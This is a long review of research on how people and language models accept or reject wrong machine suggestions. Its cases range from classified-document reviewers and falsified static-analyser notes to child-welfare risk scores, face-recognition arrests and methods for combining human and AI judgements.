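In a second experiment, seven reviewers read whole documents of up to 113 pages alongside an interactive version of the guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they took by 42%. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy, but the margin of error ranges from an 85% fall to a 113% rise, so they could have reduced accuracy severely.

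### Confidence in shared errors

Reviewers in the second experiment were usually more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The exception was classified documents that the software labeled unclassified, where reviewers who wrongly agreed with the label were more confident than those who correctly disagreed. This evidence is weak because each reviewer could see at most two wrong suggestions and the researchers ran no significance tests.

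But a sensible reviewer would show the same pattern. Suppose the reviewer is right 75% of the time and the software two-thirds of the time, with two equally common classes and independent errors. The reviewer's answer is then right 86% of the time when it matches the software's, but only 60% of the time when it doesn't. The reviewer can see whether the answers match but not whether the software is right, so they should be more confident when they accept a wrong label than when they correctly reject one.

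The documents may also contribute to reviewers' confidence. If the secret in a document is hard to spot, a reviewer may find nothing suspicious and be fairly sure of their answer even without the software. Reviewers answered only once, so the experiment can't show how much confidence the suggestion added.

A laboratory that sent only low-confidence decisions to a second reader would recheck many correct rejections and miss the errors the first reviewer shared with the machine. To catch those, it would also need to recheck some suggestions the reviewer had confidently accepted, preferably with a reader who couldn't see the machine's labels.

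Asking reviewers whether a suggestion influenced them is not a reliable way to find out. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, had 108 people decide whether phrases described a laptop or a jacket. On ten ambiguous phrases, people were 76% accurate with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. Yet 56% of those who saw the wrong suggestions said they had not been influenced. If all of them had been unaffected and scored 69%, the rest would have averaged about 8%, and scores would have varied much more than they did. Some people must therefore have been influenced without realising or admitting it.

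Software can avoid this by leaving the label blank when it is unsure. At face value, these figures imply that a suggestion on an ambiguous phrase improves accuracy only if it is right more than about 79% of the time. People rated software that left blanks as no less competent or trustworthy.

### When a correction takes typing

The International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert review of AI's risks, cites an experiment in which people corrected fewer wrong labels if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect, and half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.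 The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

The percentages in the table below are calculated from a regression in a doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025). They are for the regression's reference group, averaged over the experiment's other conditions. "Sceptical" participants scored below the median on a survey of attitudes to AI taken a week before the experiment, and "favourable" participants scored at or above it.

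| | Sceptical, no typing | Sceptical, typing required | Favourable, no typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures accepted | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| Right figures marked incorrect | 39% | 31% | 36% |
| d′ for telling wrong figures from right ones | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Having to type made participants accept more wrong figures but reject fewer right ones. The International AI Safety Report mentions only the first effect. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with typing (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared in the regression. Typing seems to have made participants less willing to reject a figure without making them worse at recognising errors.

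The obvious explanation is that reviewers were avoiding work, but having to type the right figure may also have made them check the AI's answer. They first had to find the figure in the table, and might then discover that the AI had given the right one. This would explain why the requirement was so effective at keeping reviewers from rejecting correct figures. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, which would remove the extra effort but also this check.

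Some of the benefit may come from a single table. Only 21% of participants accepted its correct figure for the company BlackBerry, because checking it took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting. That table probably accounts for most rejections of correct figures. With fewer tables like it, requiring participants to type might have lowered accuracy.

The difference between sceptical and favourable participants looks more like a difference in the ability to tell right figures from wrong ones. Favourable participants rejected slightly fewer right figures but considerably fewer wrong ones. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may be responsible. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. In the dissertation's regression, though, some ethnic differences in accepting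 wrong figures were larger than the difference by attitude, as was the gap between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Making the AI's first three figures all correct or all wrong also had no clear effect, perhaps because these participants, unlike those in the ship experiments, had to notice the errors themselves. The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules.

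### A small cost when errors are rare

More than half of the scored figures were wrong, a far higher error rate than is normal for software people choose to use. When errors are rare, even a little time or effort per correction can change the best policy.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 figures, of which 20 are wrong. If 60% of the wrong figures and 1% of the right ones look odd, the reviewer will notice 12 wrong figures and about 10 right ones. Changing all 22 removes 12 errors, assuming the reviewer always replaces a wrong figure with the right one, but adds 10 new errors, leaving only two fewer than before. If the effort of making one change matters more than about a tenth as much as the harm from one error, the reviewer does best to accept every figure.

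If 500 of the 1,000 figures were wrong, the same reviewer would remove 300 errors and add 5. Corrections would then be worth making unless the work of making each one was nearly as bad as leaving an error in place.

Accepting every suggestion may suit the reviewer but be a bad policy for their employer. A reviewer paid by the form loses time by typing a correction, while an uncorrected error usually harms somebody else. One remedy would be to make reviewers type the figure whether or not they agree with it, so that both answers take the same work. The best policy also depends on which error is worse. Releasing a secret is much worse than classifying a harmless paragraph, so a document reviewer may be right to act on weak suspicions even when most of them are false.

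### Language models as reviewers

Large language models now review other software's labels too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that inspect computer code for security flaws with the help of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each model was asked whether individual functions were safe or vulnerable. The functions came in pairs, one with a known flaw and the other with that flaw repaired. The analyser's notes listed which safety checks were present and which were missing.

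Liu and Gao then falsified some notes, using either a false assurance that a flawed function contained the check it was missing or a false alarm that a repaired function lacked the check. The models could have disproved either kind of note by reading the code. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models true notes about the same parts of the code.

False assurances did more damage than false alarms. When given false assurances, one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, identified 64% of flawed functions, down from 75%. False alarms increased its clearance rate for repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led it to look at the check that was supposedly missing.

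Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven new models. Compared with true notes, false assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The gap between the two effects, which measures the asymmetry, was 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). The gap was in the same direction for six of the seven models.

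In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. It could often recognise both when a separate prompt asked it to check each claim against the code:

| | Rejected when false | Rejected when true |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances | 76% | 2% |
| Alarms | 79% | 45% |

Liu and Gao conclude that the asymmetry comes mainly from whether the model checks a claim. But the last column suggests that the model resisted false alarms partly because it tended to reject alarms in general, since it also rejected nearly half of the true ones. It was much better at telling false claims from true ones among assurances (d′ of about 2.8) than among alarms (about 0.9), even though it usually left assurances unchecked.

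Disproving an assurance may also be harder than disproving an alarm, because it requires showing that a check appears nowhere in the function. Of 57 pairs of functions, the model rejected every false assurance in 36 pairs and every false alarm in 48.

### Separate checking and answering first

The most successful remedy was to check each note in a separate step, then show the model which notes the code contradicted. In a test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84% with false assurances, but the gain was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, hiding the contradicted notes helped less than showing them marked as contradicted.

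Answering before seeing the notes raised accuracy under false assurances by only 5 points. It also helped the model use true notes, which had otherwise made little difference, but Liu and Gao tried it with only one model and did not include it in the final test. They also told the model in the prompt that the tool was sometimes wrong and that it should keep its first verdict unless the code gave it a reason to change. Any benefit may have come from these instructions rather than from answering first, so the result is not directly comparable to cognitive forcing in people.

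Instructions alone did not reliably improve accuracy. When assurances were presented as claims to verify, accuracy rose by 18 points on the first set of functions but by only about 8 on a new set, where the gain was not significant. Printing the contradicting line of code beside a false assurance didn't help either.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Like these models, Skitka's students often left the available evidence unchecked, and telling them to check it did not help. The document reviewers resembled the models more closely, since they missed classified paragraphs that software had labeled unclassified but spent longer on unclassified paragraphs that it had labeled classified. The Greek teachers studied by Goulas and colleagues also corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones, whoever had given the mark.

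But people don't always check alarms more carefully than all-clears. Skitka's students obeyed most false directives, and the students looking for the digit 3 stopped using the aid's all-clears when false alarms were common.

The causes may differ as well. The effort of typing a correction discouraged Beck's participants, but it can't explain why language models accept assurances, because typing takes them no such effort. The models also judged each function separately, so they couldn't gain or lose trust in the analyser over time, as people did with the ship-classification aid. Liu and Gao think an alarm prompts the models to search for the missing check, while an assurance ends the search. They base this partly on the models' written answers, which may not show how the models reached their verdicts.

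## Two cases from working practice: child-welfare risk scores and police face matches

Researchers can give people wrong labels in a laboratory, but it would be unethical to do this to people deciding whether a child is in danger. For two and a half years, however, a software fault gave child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, risk scores that were often wrong. On the whole, the staff coped well. Police officers who accepted wrong matches from face-recognition software seem to have done much worse, although the evidence about them is much weaker.

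### A fault that the staff didn't know about

The hotline's screeners take reports about children and decide whether to send an investigator. The law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, so the studies below cover only reports where screeners have a choice.

In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It used county records to predict whether a child would be reported again and whether a court would remove the child from home. Screeners saw one score from 1 to 20, the highest that any child in the report received on either prediction. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also flagged the report, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. Unlike the score, the flag works like a label, because it suggests an answer that the screener must accept or reject.

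The fault made some database queries return zero when the true number was higher, so a family with several earlier reports might count as having none. The county later recalculated the scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the corrected scores to study about 11,800 reports from the tool's first 17 months. According to counts in a follow-up paper by the same researchers, the displayed score was too low in 53% of reports, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, though most of the errors were small.

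Screeners saw only the displayed score, so the researchers could compare reports with the same displayed score but different corrected scores. If screeners had simply followed the tool, they would have sent investigators equally often whatever the corrected score was.

| What the screener saw | What the tool should have shown | Reports sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
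| A score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| A flag | A flag, in nearly all cases | 66% |
| A flag | No flag | 57% |

In the first two rows, screeners told the two groups apart with a d′ of about 0.8, without help from the tool. The investigations suggest they were right. More than half of the underestimated reports they passed on led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. Investigators don't see the score, so they weren't just following it.

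Screeners were also about equally likely to forward reports that deserved a flag regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

### Wrong flags

The evidence that screeners resisted wrong flags is much weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the drop from 66% to 57%, but the follow-up paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), counts only 41 wrongly flagged reports in a slightly different sample. With so few reports, the margin of error around 57% is about 15 points either way.

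Their regression suggests that screeners may have relied too much on wrong flags. The odds that they sent a wrongly flagged report for investigation were about 2.4 times the odds for a comparable report without a flag, and investigators seemed less likely to find that the family needed services. Neither result met the researchers' strict threshold for significance. If the effect is real, it may be because screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, which made rejecting one more work than accepting it, as typing a correction did for Beck's participants.

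### Did screeners spot the errors?

Screeners didn't know about the fault, so they weren't deliberately correcting for it. A screener who formed their own view of the family and gave the score some weight would produce the same pattern without suspecting that a score was wrong.

The fault was also not random. Because it turned counts into zeros, it mostly affected families with something on file. Reports with scores that were too low led to services more often than correctly scored reports with the same corrected score, so screeners may have been responding to dangers that even the corrected score missed. That would still be good judgement, but it makes the fault less useful as a natural experiment than it first appears.

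Screeners did take the tool into account. After it was introduced, they passed on 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. Yet 69% of the reports that deserved a flag didn't display one. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to the records in general.

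### What else screeners could see

The screeners most likely succeeded because they had good evidence besides the score. They had heard the caller's account, and they could open the same county records that the tool used, where the numbers were still correct. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report that each call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the paperwork, and that the score appeared only after the screener had entered the details. Screeners had usually learned a good deal about the family before they saw the score, though this wasn't cognitive forcing, because they didn't have to commit to an answer first.

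Screeners may also have been wary of the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites interviews in which they said they knew little about how it worked and found it unreliable. The tool's scores came without explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing screeners the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the original records.

Many screeners had done the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might be less able to work without it. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners with 16 who started later and 49 temporary staff. The newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely, and the senior screeners sent more reports for investigation at every score. But the researchers found no evidence that senior screeners compensated better for the fault. With so few senior screeners, the comparison could have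 missed a modest advantage. Still, the result fits the idea that access to correct records mattered more than years of practice without the tool.

### Was the tool better alone?

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used corrected scores to compare the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. In their first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and screeners for 46.5%. After the county supplied better data and advised the researchers to select cases differently, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for screeners. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that this standard favours the tool, because it uses outcomes that the tool was built to predict and screeners weren't trying to predict.

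The finding that screeners' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool's also held in the new data. The tool alone would have sent 68% of Black children and 50% of white children for investigation, while screeners sent 50% and 43%. Screeners sent fewer children overall, which could explain part of the difference, but when Fogliato and colleagues held the overall rate constant, they still found a gap of 15 percentage points for the tool and 9 for screeners.

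A comparison with the years before the tool was introduced is more useful to a county deciding whether to adopt one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if a report involved a Black child, and afterwards this gap shrank by about 3 points. Judging by which children courts later removed from home, screeners also made fewer errors of both kinds, for Black and white children alike. That suggests they got better at telling high-risk reports from low-risk ones and didn't just change how readily they ordered investigations, even though the fault was present for most of the time they used the tool. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, and a before-and-after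 comparison can't rule out that other changes at the county contributed to the results.

A randomised experiment at another agency had a similar result. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), gave child-protection workers access to a risk score at random and found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers had the score. The pattern of results suggested that having the score let workers concentrate on other important details of the allegations.

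### Arrests after a face match

In a typical police search, face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs and returns the most similar faces. A person then decides whether any of them shows the suspect.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. In his complaint, he accuses the detective of failing to verify his identity adequately. He also says that under the department's own policy, a face match is only a lead and cannot establish a suspect's identity.

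In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to continue, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits. Judges generally assume this early in a case that the complaint is true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the detective checked.

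In July 2025 US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. The arrest followed a face match in an investigation by police in Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports her allegation that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating evidence. She lived hundreds of miles from Fargo, which didn't rule her out but was a good reason to check where she had been. Police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face-recognition software.

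If these complaints are accurate, the officers never looked for contrary evidence, rather than weighing it and discounting it. This is automation bias in its original sense. Florence's policy apparently didn't prevent it, much as telling Skitka's students to verify each directive had no detectable effect.

Officers may also rely on a match from a system their department doesn't run. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes a Nevada lawsuit over an arrest that followed a match by a private security system. The city's liability may depend on how well it trained its officers.

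CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. As with the Patriot shootdowns, this count can't give a rate of over-reliance, because it leaves out the wrong matches that officers rejected. The count is probably also too low, since people who plead guilty or whose charges are quietly dropped seldom make the news.

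### Why looking at the two photographs is a weak check

A reviewer can compare the suspect's picture with the match. But the software chose that face from a huge number because it looks like the suspect, so the two faces will tend to look alike even when the match is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer can tell two photographs of the same person from photographs of two random strangers with a d′ of 1.5, and that seeing the word "match" lowers their threshold for answering "same person" by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that any stranger the software picks looks like the person being searched for, which reduces the reviewer's d′ to 0.5.

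| | Accepted with no label | Accepted when the screen shows "match" |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 77% | 89% |
| Random strangers | 23% | 40% |
| Look-alikes | 60% | 77% |

The label adds 17 points to the rate at which reviewers accept wrong matches, although it doesn't change how well they can see. The choice of look-alikes adds 37 points.

Suppose that the culprit is in the database for half of all searches, and that the software ranks the culprit first in 95% of those. If the software always returns somebody, its top match is right in 47.5% of all searches. When this reviewer agrees with a displayed match, the chance that it is right rises only to 51%. Then checking the suspect's alibi is far more informative. If the check clears 80% of innocent suspects and 2% of guilty ones, a suspect it clears has less than a 3% chance of being the culprit, and one it doesn't clear has an 84% chance.

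Asking a witness to pick the suspect out of a line-up is not a fully independent check on a face match, because the witness may choose the wrong person for the same reason the software did.

These figures are invented, but guidance did produce a shift of this kind when Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues designed three experiments on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They varied the accuracy that people were told the AI had, the share of pairs showing different people, and whether the AI gave a similarity rating as well as a verdict. The share of pairs showing different people matters especially when applying laboratory results to police work, where the share of wrong matches depends on how often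 the culprit is in the database. The similarity of the mismatched faces also matters, because reviewers will do better in an experiment that uses random strangers than they would on real search results.

### Some reviewers are much better than others

People differ greatly in how well they recognise faces. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared people's judgements of how similar faces were with those of six commercial and open-source systems. Nearly 4,000 people also took a standard test of face recognition. The highest scorers' judgements were much more likely to match the algorithms', according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, but the pattern varied between systems.

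Dobolyi argues that organisations should measure how good their reviewers are, just as they measure an AI model. This seems clearly right, since an average reviewer may well be less accurate than the software. But a reviewer who agrees with an algorithm about which faces look similar won't necessarily catch its mistakes. If strong recognisers see faces much as the software does, the same look-alikes may fool them. They would then be more accurate than other reviewers overall, but less useful as a second opinion than their accuracy suggests. To find out, researchers would need to test strong and weak recognisers on the software's false matches.

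### Why the hotline and the police may differ

Screeners had the family's correct records on their computers and a caller's account that the tool never used. A detective reviewing a face match has mostly the same picture the software analyzed, and has to go out and find any other evidence. The detective can accept the match quickly but may need days to check an alibi, whereas a screener can learn a lot in the half hour that every call takes anyway.

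Skill probably matters more for the face reviewer than for the child-welfare screener. An average screener can read that a family has had six earlier reports, but an average reviewer may be unable to tell that two similar faces belong to different people, no matter how long they look. Training reviewers to look harder would probably help less than requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

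The consequences of errors also fall on different people. If a screener closes a report and the child is later hurt, the screener and the county may face blame. A needless investigation mainly burdens the family. Screeners were good at avoiding wrongly closed reports when scores were too low, and the clearest hint of over-reliance was in needless investigations, when flags were wrong. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when they could be blamed for an error, but with so few wrong flags the evidence is only suggestive. A wrong arrest mainly harms the person jailed. Lawsuits such as Osorio's may make the police bear some of the consequences, provided that courts continue to refuse immunity.

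The two sets of cases may differ partly because researchers obtained them in different ways. Allegheny County supplied thousands of decisions, good and bad, including those in which screeners overruled the score. Police departments could produce comparable evidence by recording every search, every face the software returned, the reviewer's decision before and after any further checks, and the outcome of the case.

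## When the machine's own sources disagree, and when person and machine share evidence

When a detective agrees with face-recognition software, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied mostly on the same picture. The same can be true of agreement between sources within an aid that combines several kinds of data, such as photographs and written records. Such an aid usually gives one label, which hides whether its sources agreed. Showing operators what each source suggests might help them decide which labels to reject, but only if they know how much weight to give agreement and disagreement.

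### Is this car overpriced?

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this idea with used cars. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars but didn't do so for a living. Each person judged whether each of 16 cars was reasonably priced or overpriced, after seeing photographs and specifications such as mileage and year. Three car experts had decided the right answers.

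The aid was a language model, GPT-5.1. The researchers asked it to label each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. They included the asking price each time. The label based on both was used as the overall label. The photograph and specification labels disagreed for half the cars. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall label was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two labels agreed. Agreement therefore did not predict whether the overall label was right.

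Everyone saw the overall label. Three of the four groups, each of 60 people, also saw the labels by data type, a short explanation, or both.

| What participants saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall label only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With labels by data type | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

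Mishra and colleagues call the last column "appropriate reliance", which in a two-class task is the same as accuracy. It rose by 5.1 percentage points from the first group to the last, mostly because participants accepted more labels overall (65% in the first group and 74% in the last). Someone who accepted labels at random at those rates would have been right 57.5% and 62% of the time, which accounts for about 4.6 of the 5.1 points. Participants weren't getting better at spotting errors, and their d′ for telling wrong labels from right ones was between 0.2 and 0.4 in every group.

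All four groups would have done better by accepting every label, which would have scored 75%. When three in four labels are right, people who can barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones should reject almost none. Participants had little chance to discover this, because they never learned whether an answer was correct. Nobody judged the cars without the aid, so the experiment can't show how much the aid helped.

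### What participants made of agreement

Showing participants a separate label for each data type changed their behaviour only when the two labels agreed. For those cars, seeing the labels raised acceptance of correct suggestions from 71% to 80% and lowered rejection of wrong suggestions from 37.5% to 25%. When the two labels conflicted, participants accepted about 69% of correct suggestions and rejected about 46% of wrong ones, whether or not they could see the conflict.

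Participants treated agreement between the photograph label and the specification label as confirmation, without knowing whether it was. It was reasonable to find agreement reassuring, because two labels that were each right 70% of the time and made errors independently would be right 84% of the time when they agreed. But both labels came from the same model, which was given the same asking price each time, so they could easily share a mistake.

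It is less clear why participants ignored disagreement. There were only two possible answers, so when the photographs and specifications conflicted, the overall label still matched one of them. Participants therefore saw two labels against one, which may have looked like a majority. The explanations didn't help them resolve the conflict, because each covered only its own kind of data and the researchers had barred the overall explanation from hinting at any disagreement.

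Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate labels only when they conflict. This would remove the false reassurance of matching labels, but it would not by itself help anyone catch errors, because the display made no difference for cars with conflicting labels. Operators would also need to know how often the overall label is wrong when its sources disagree. In this experiment, it was wrong no more often than usual in those cases. In a real system, conflict might be a good warning, as the mismatched sounds and pictures could have been for physicians using the failing heart-sound classifier.

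### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator's agreement with an aid can mislead in the same way. Suppose the aid's evidence makes a label 90% likely to be right, and the operator's own cues make the same label 80% likely. If the evidence is independent and the classes are equally common, the label is 97% likely to be right (odds of 9 × 4 = 36 to 1). But if the aid has already used everything the operator knows, its odds of 9 to 1 already include the operator's cues, and the label is still only 90% likely to be right. An operator who answers "97%" will be wrong nearly four times as often as they expect.

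Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how it affects accuracy. They define overlap as the share of the aid's evidence that the operator already has.

Suppose an operator has ten equally informative cues about a ship, six pointing to a cargo ship and four to a fishing boat. An aid has seen only three of the same cues, all pointing to a fishing boat. The aid adds no new evidence, but an operator who treats its cues as new will count six for a cargo ship and seven for a fishing boat, and will abandon the better answer.

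A worse aid, using only one of the ten cues, could not have changed the operator's answer. A much better aid, using all ten, would not have changed it either, because it would have doubled the counts on both sides, to 12 and 8. Improving an aid can therefore lower the operator's accuracy at first, because the aid gains enough weight to overturn good answers before it uses enough cues to be worth following.

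Giving the aid too little weight can offset the mistake of not noticing the overlap. If the operator counts the aid's three cues at half their value, the cargo ship still has the higher score, 6 to 5.5.

### How much harm double-counting does

In the model, each source has a capability, which measures how much its evidence reveals. A source with capability *C* is right with probability Φ(√(*C*/2)) when it decides alone, where Φ converts standard deviations on a normal curve into a probability. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a capability of 1.42, and 90% to 3.28.

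Let *H* be the operator's capability, *A* the aid's, λ the overlap, and *b* the weight the operator gives to the aid's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. Kong and colleagues call this weight "trust", though it is closer to reliance. An operator who ignores the overlap is right with probability

Φ( (*H* + *bA*) / √(2*H* + 2*b*(*b* + 2λ)*A*) )

The aid makes this operator less accurate than working alone when

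*A* < *H*(*b* + 2λ − 2)/*b*

If the operator takes the aid at face value, this can happen only if they already have more than half of the aid's evidence. If they give the aid half weight, they must already have more than three-quarters of it.

The table applies the formula to an operator who is 80% accurate alone. The weak aid is 67% accurate and shares 90% of its evidence with the operator. The strong aid is 90% accurate and uses everything the operator knows, plus other evidence.

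| Weight given to the aid | Accuracy with the weak aid | Accuracy with the strong aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.25 | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 87.1% |
| 1 (face value) | 79.0% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 89.5% |

Giving the weak aid too much weight hurts performance, but giving it too little does not. The reverse is true of the strong aid, and even an operator who gives it double weight does slightly worse than the aid alone. An operator who correctly allowed for the overlap between their own evidence and the aid's would never do worse than either source alone. If there is any overlap, an operator who ignores it will eventually do worse than the aid alone as the aid improves.

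Double-counting appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. If the weak aid were 55% accurate, this operator would be right 79.8% of the time, so improving the aid to 67% lowers their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even with complete overlap, an 80% accurate operator who took an aid at face value would lose at most about 1.4 points. The false confidence may matter more, because an operator who thinks a label is 97% likely to be right may skip a check they would have made at 90%.

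Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own information. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

As one remedy, Kong and colleagues propose training aids on what people tend to miss. In their model, an aid whose evidence overlaps less with the operator's makes the operator more accurate, even if the aid itself is no more accurate. The child-welfare screeners, by contrast, had evidence that the risk tool did not use, because they had heard a caller's account.

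### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with and without a language model. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (*ChatBench*, 2025) collected the data using 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and found that a language model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be when using it. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 cases in which a person answered alone, talked to one of two language models, and answered again. They used only conversations in which the language model recommended a definite answer.

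People were right 61.2% of the time on their own and 82.4% of the time with a model. The results differed between the two models, both from 2024. The counts in the last two rows follow from the published accuracies and the number of cases where only the person or only the model was right.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 88.4% right | 78.7% right |
| People using the model | 85.1% right | 79.5% right |
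| Wrong recommendations that people corrected | 51 of about 135 | 74 of about 221 |
| Right recommendations that people rejected | 89 of about 1,025 | 66 of about 818 |

People rejected 8% or 9% of each model's right recommendations and corrected 33% to 38% of its wrong ones, so they could tell right from wrong recommendations to some extent. These rates were similar for the two models, but GPT-4o was right more often than Llama, so people had more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to correct. As a result, their final answers were less accurate than GPT-4o's recommendations and about as accurate as Llama's.

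Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the models' evidence only 0.285 of its full weight. This probably exaggerates how far people undervalued the advice, because the researchers measured the strength of a model's evidence by how often it got the same question right in about 50 attempts, which participants could not know. For a question that the model always got right, they set the chance of a right answer at 99.5%. A person who knew only that GPT-4o was right 88.4% of the time overall, and relied on it exactly that much, would appear to give it a weight of about 0.38 on such questions. For Llama, the figure would be about 0.25. The estimate of 0.285 is therefore not far from what a person who knew a model's overall accuracy might show.

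A second calculation gives better evidence of under-reliance, at least with GPT-4o. When people's first answer differed from GPT-4o's recommendation, they ended up following the recommendation 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's stated confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone.

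With Llama, the same kind of rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. People did better than a rule based on how often the model got each question right, presumably because they could read its reasoning and judge the particular answer. The used-car explanations had no such benefit, perhaps because they gave people little to check for themselves.

The estimates of overlap are much less certain. One method puts it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, with about 20% in mathematics and almost none in moral reasoning. Another puts it at 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama. By one method, people went about a third of the way towards fully allowing for overlap, and by the other they allowed for it fully. By either method, the overlap is far below the 86% at which the model starts to predict harm for people who give an aid a weight of 0.285. ChatBench therefore doesn't test the prediction that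 a better aid can lower accuracy.

### Keeping the judgements apart

Instead of teaching operators to weigh advice better, an organisation can stop showing it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI each classify the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
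3. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

With two classes, this is a majority vote among two people and an AI that skips the third vote when it can't change the result. If each person is right on a share *p* of cases, the AI on a share *a*, and all errors are independent, the rule is right on a share

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *pa*(1 − *p*)

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is, and where only the AI is. If people are 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, the combined accuracy is 93%, and 26% of cases need a second person.

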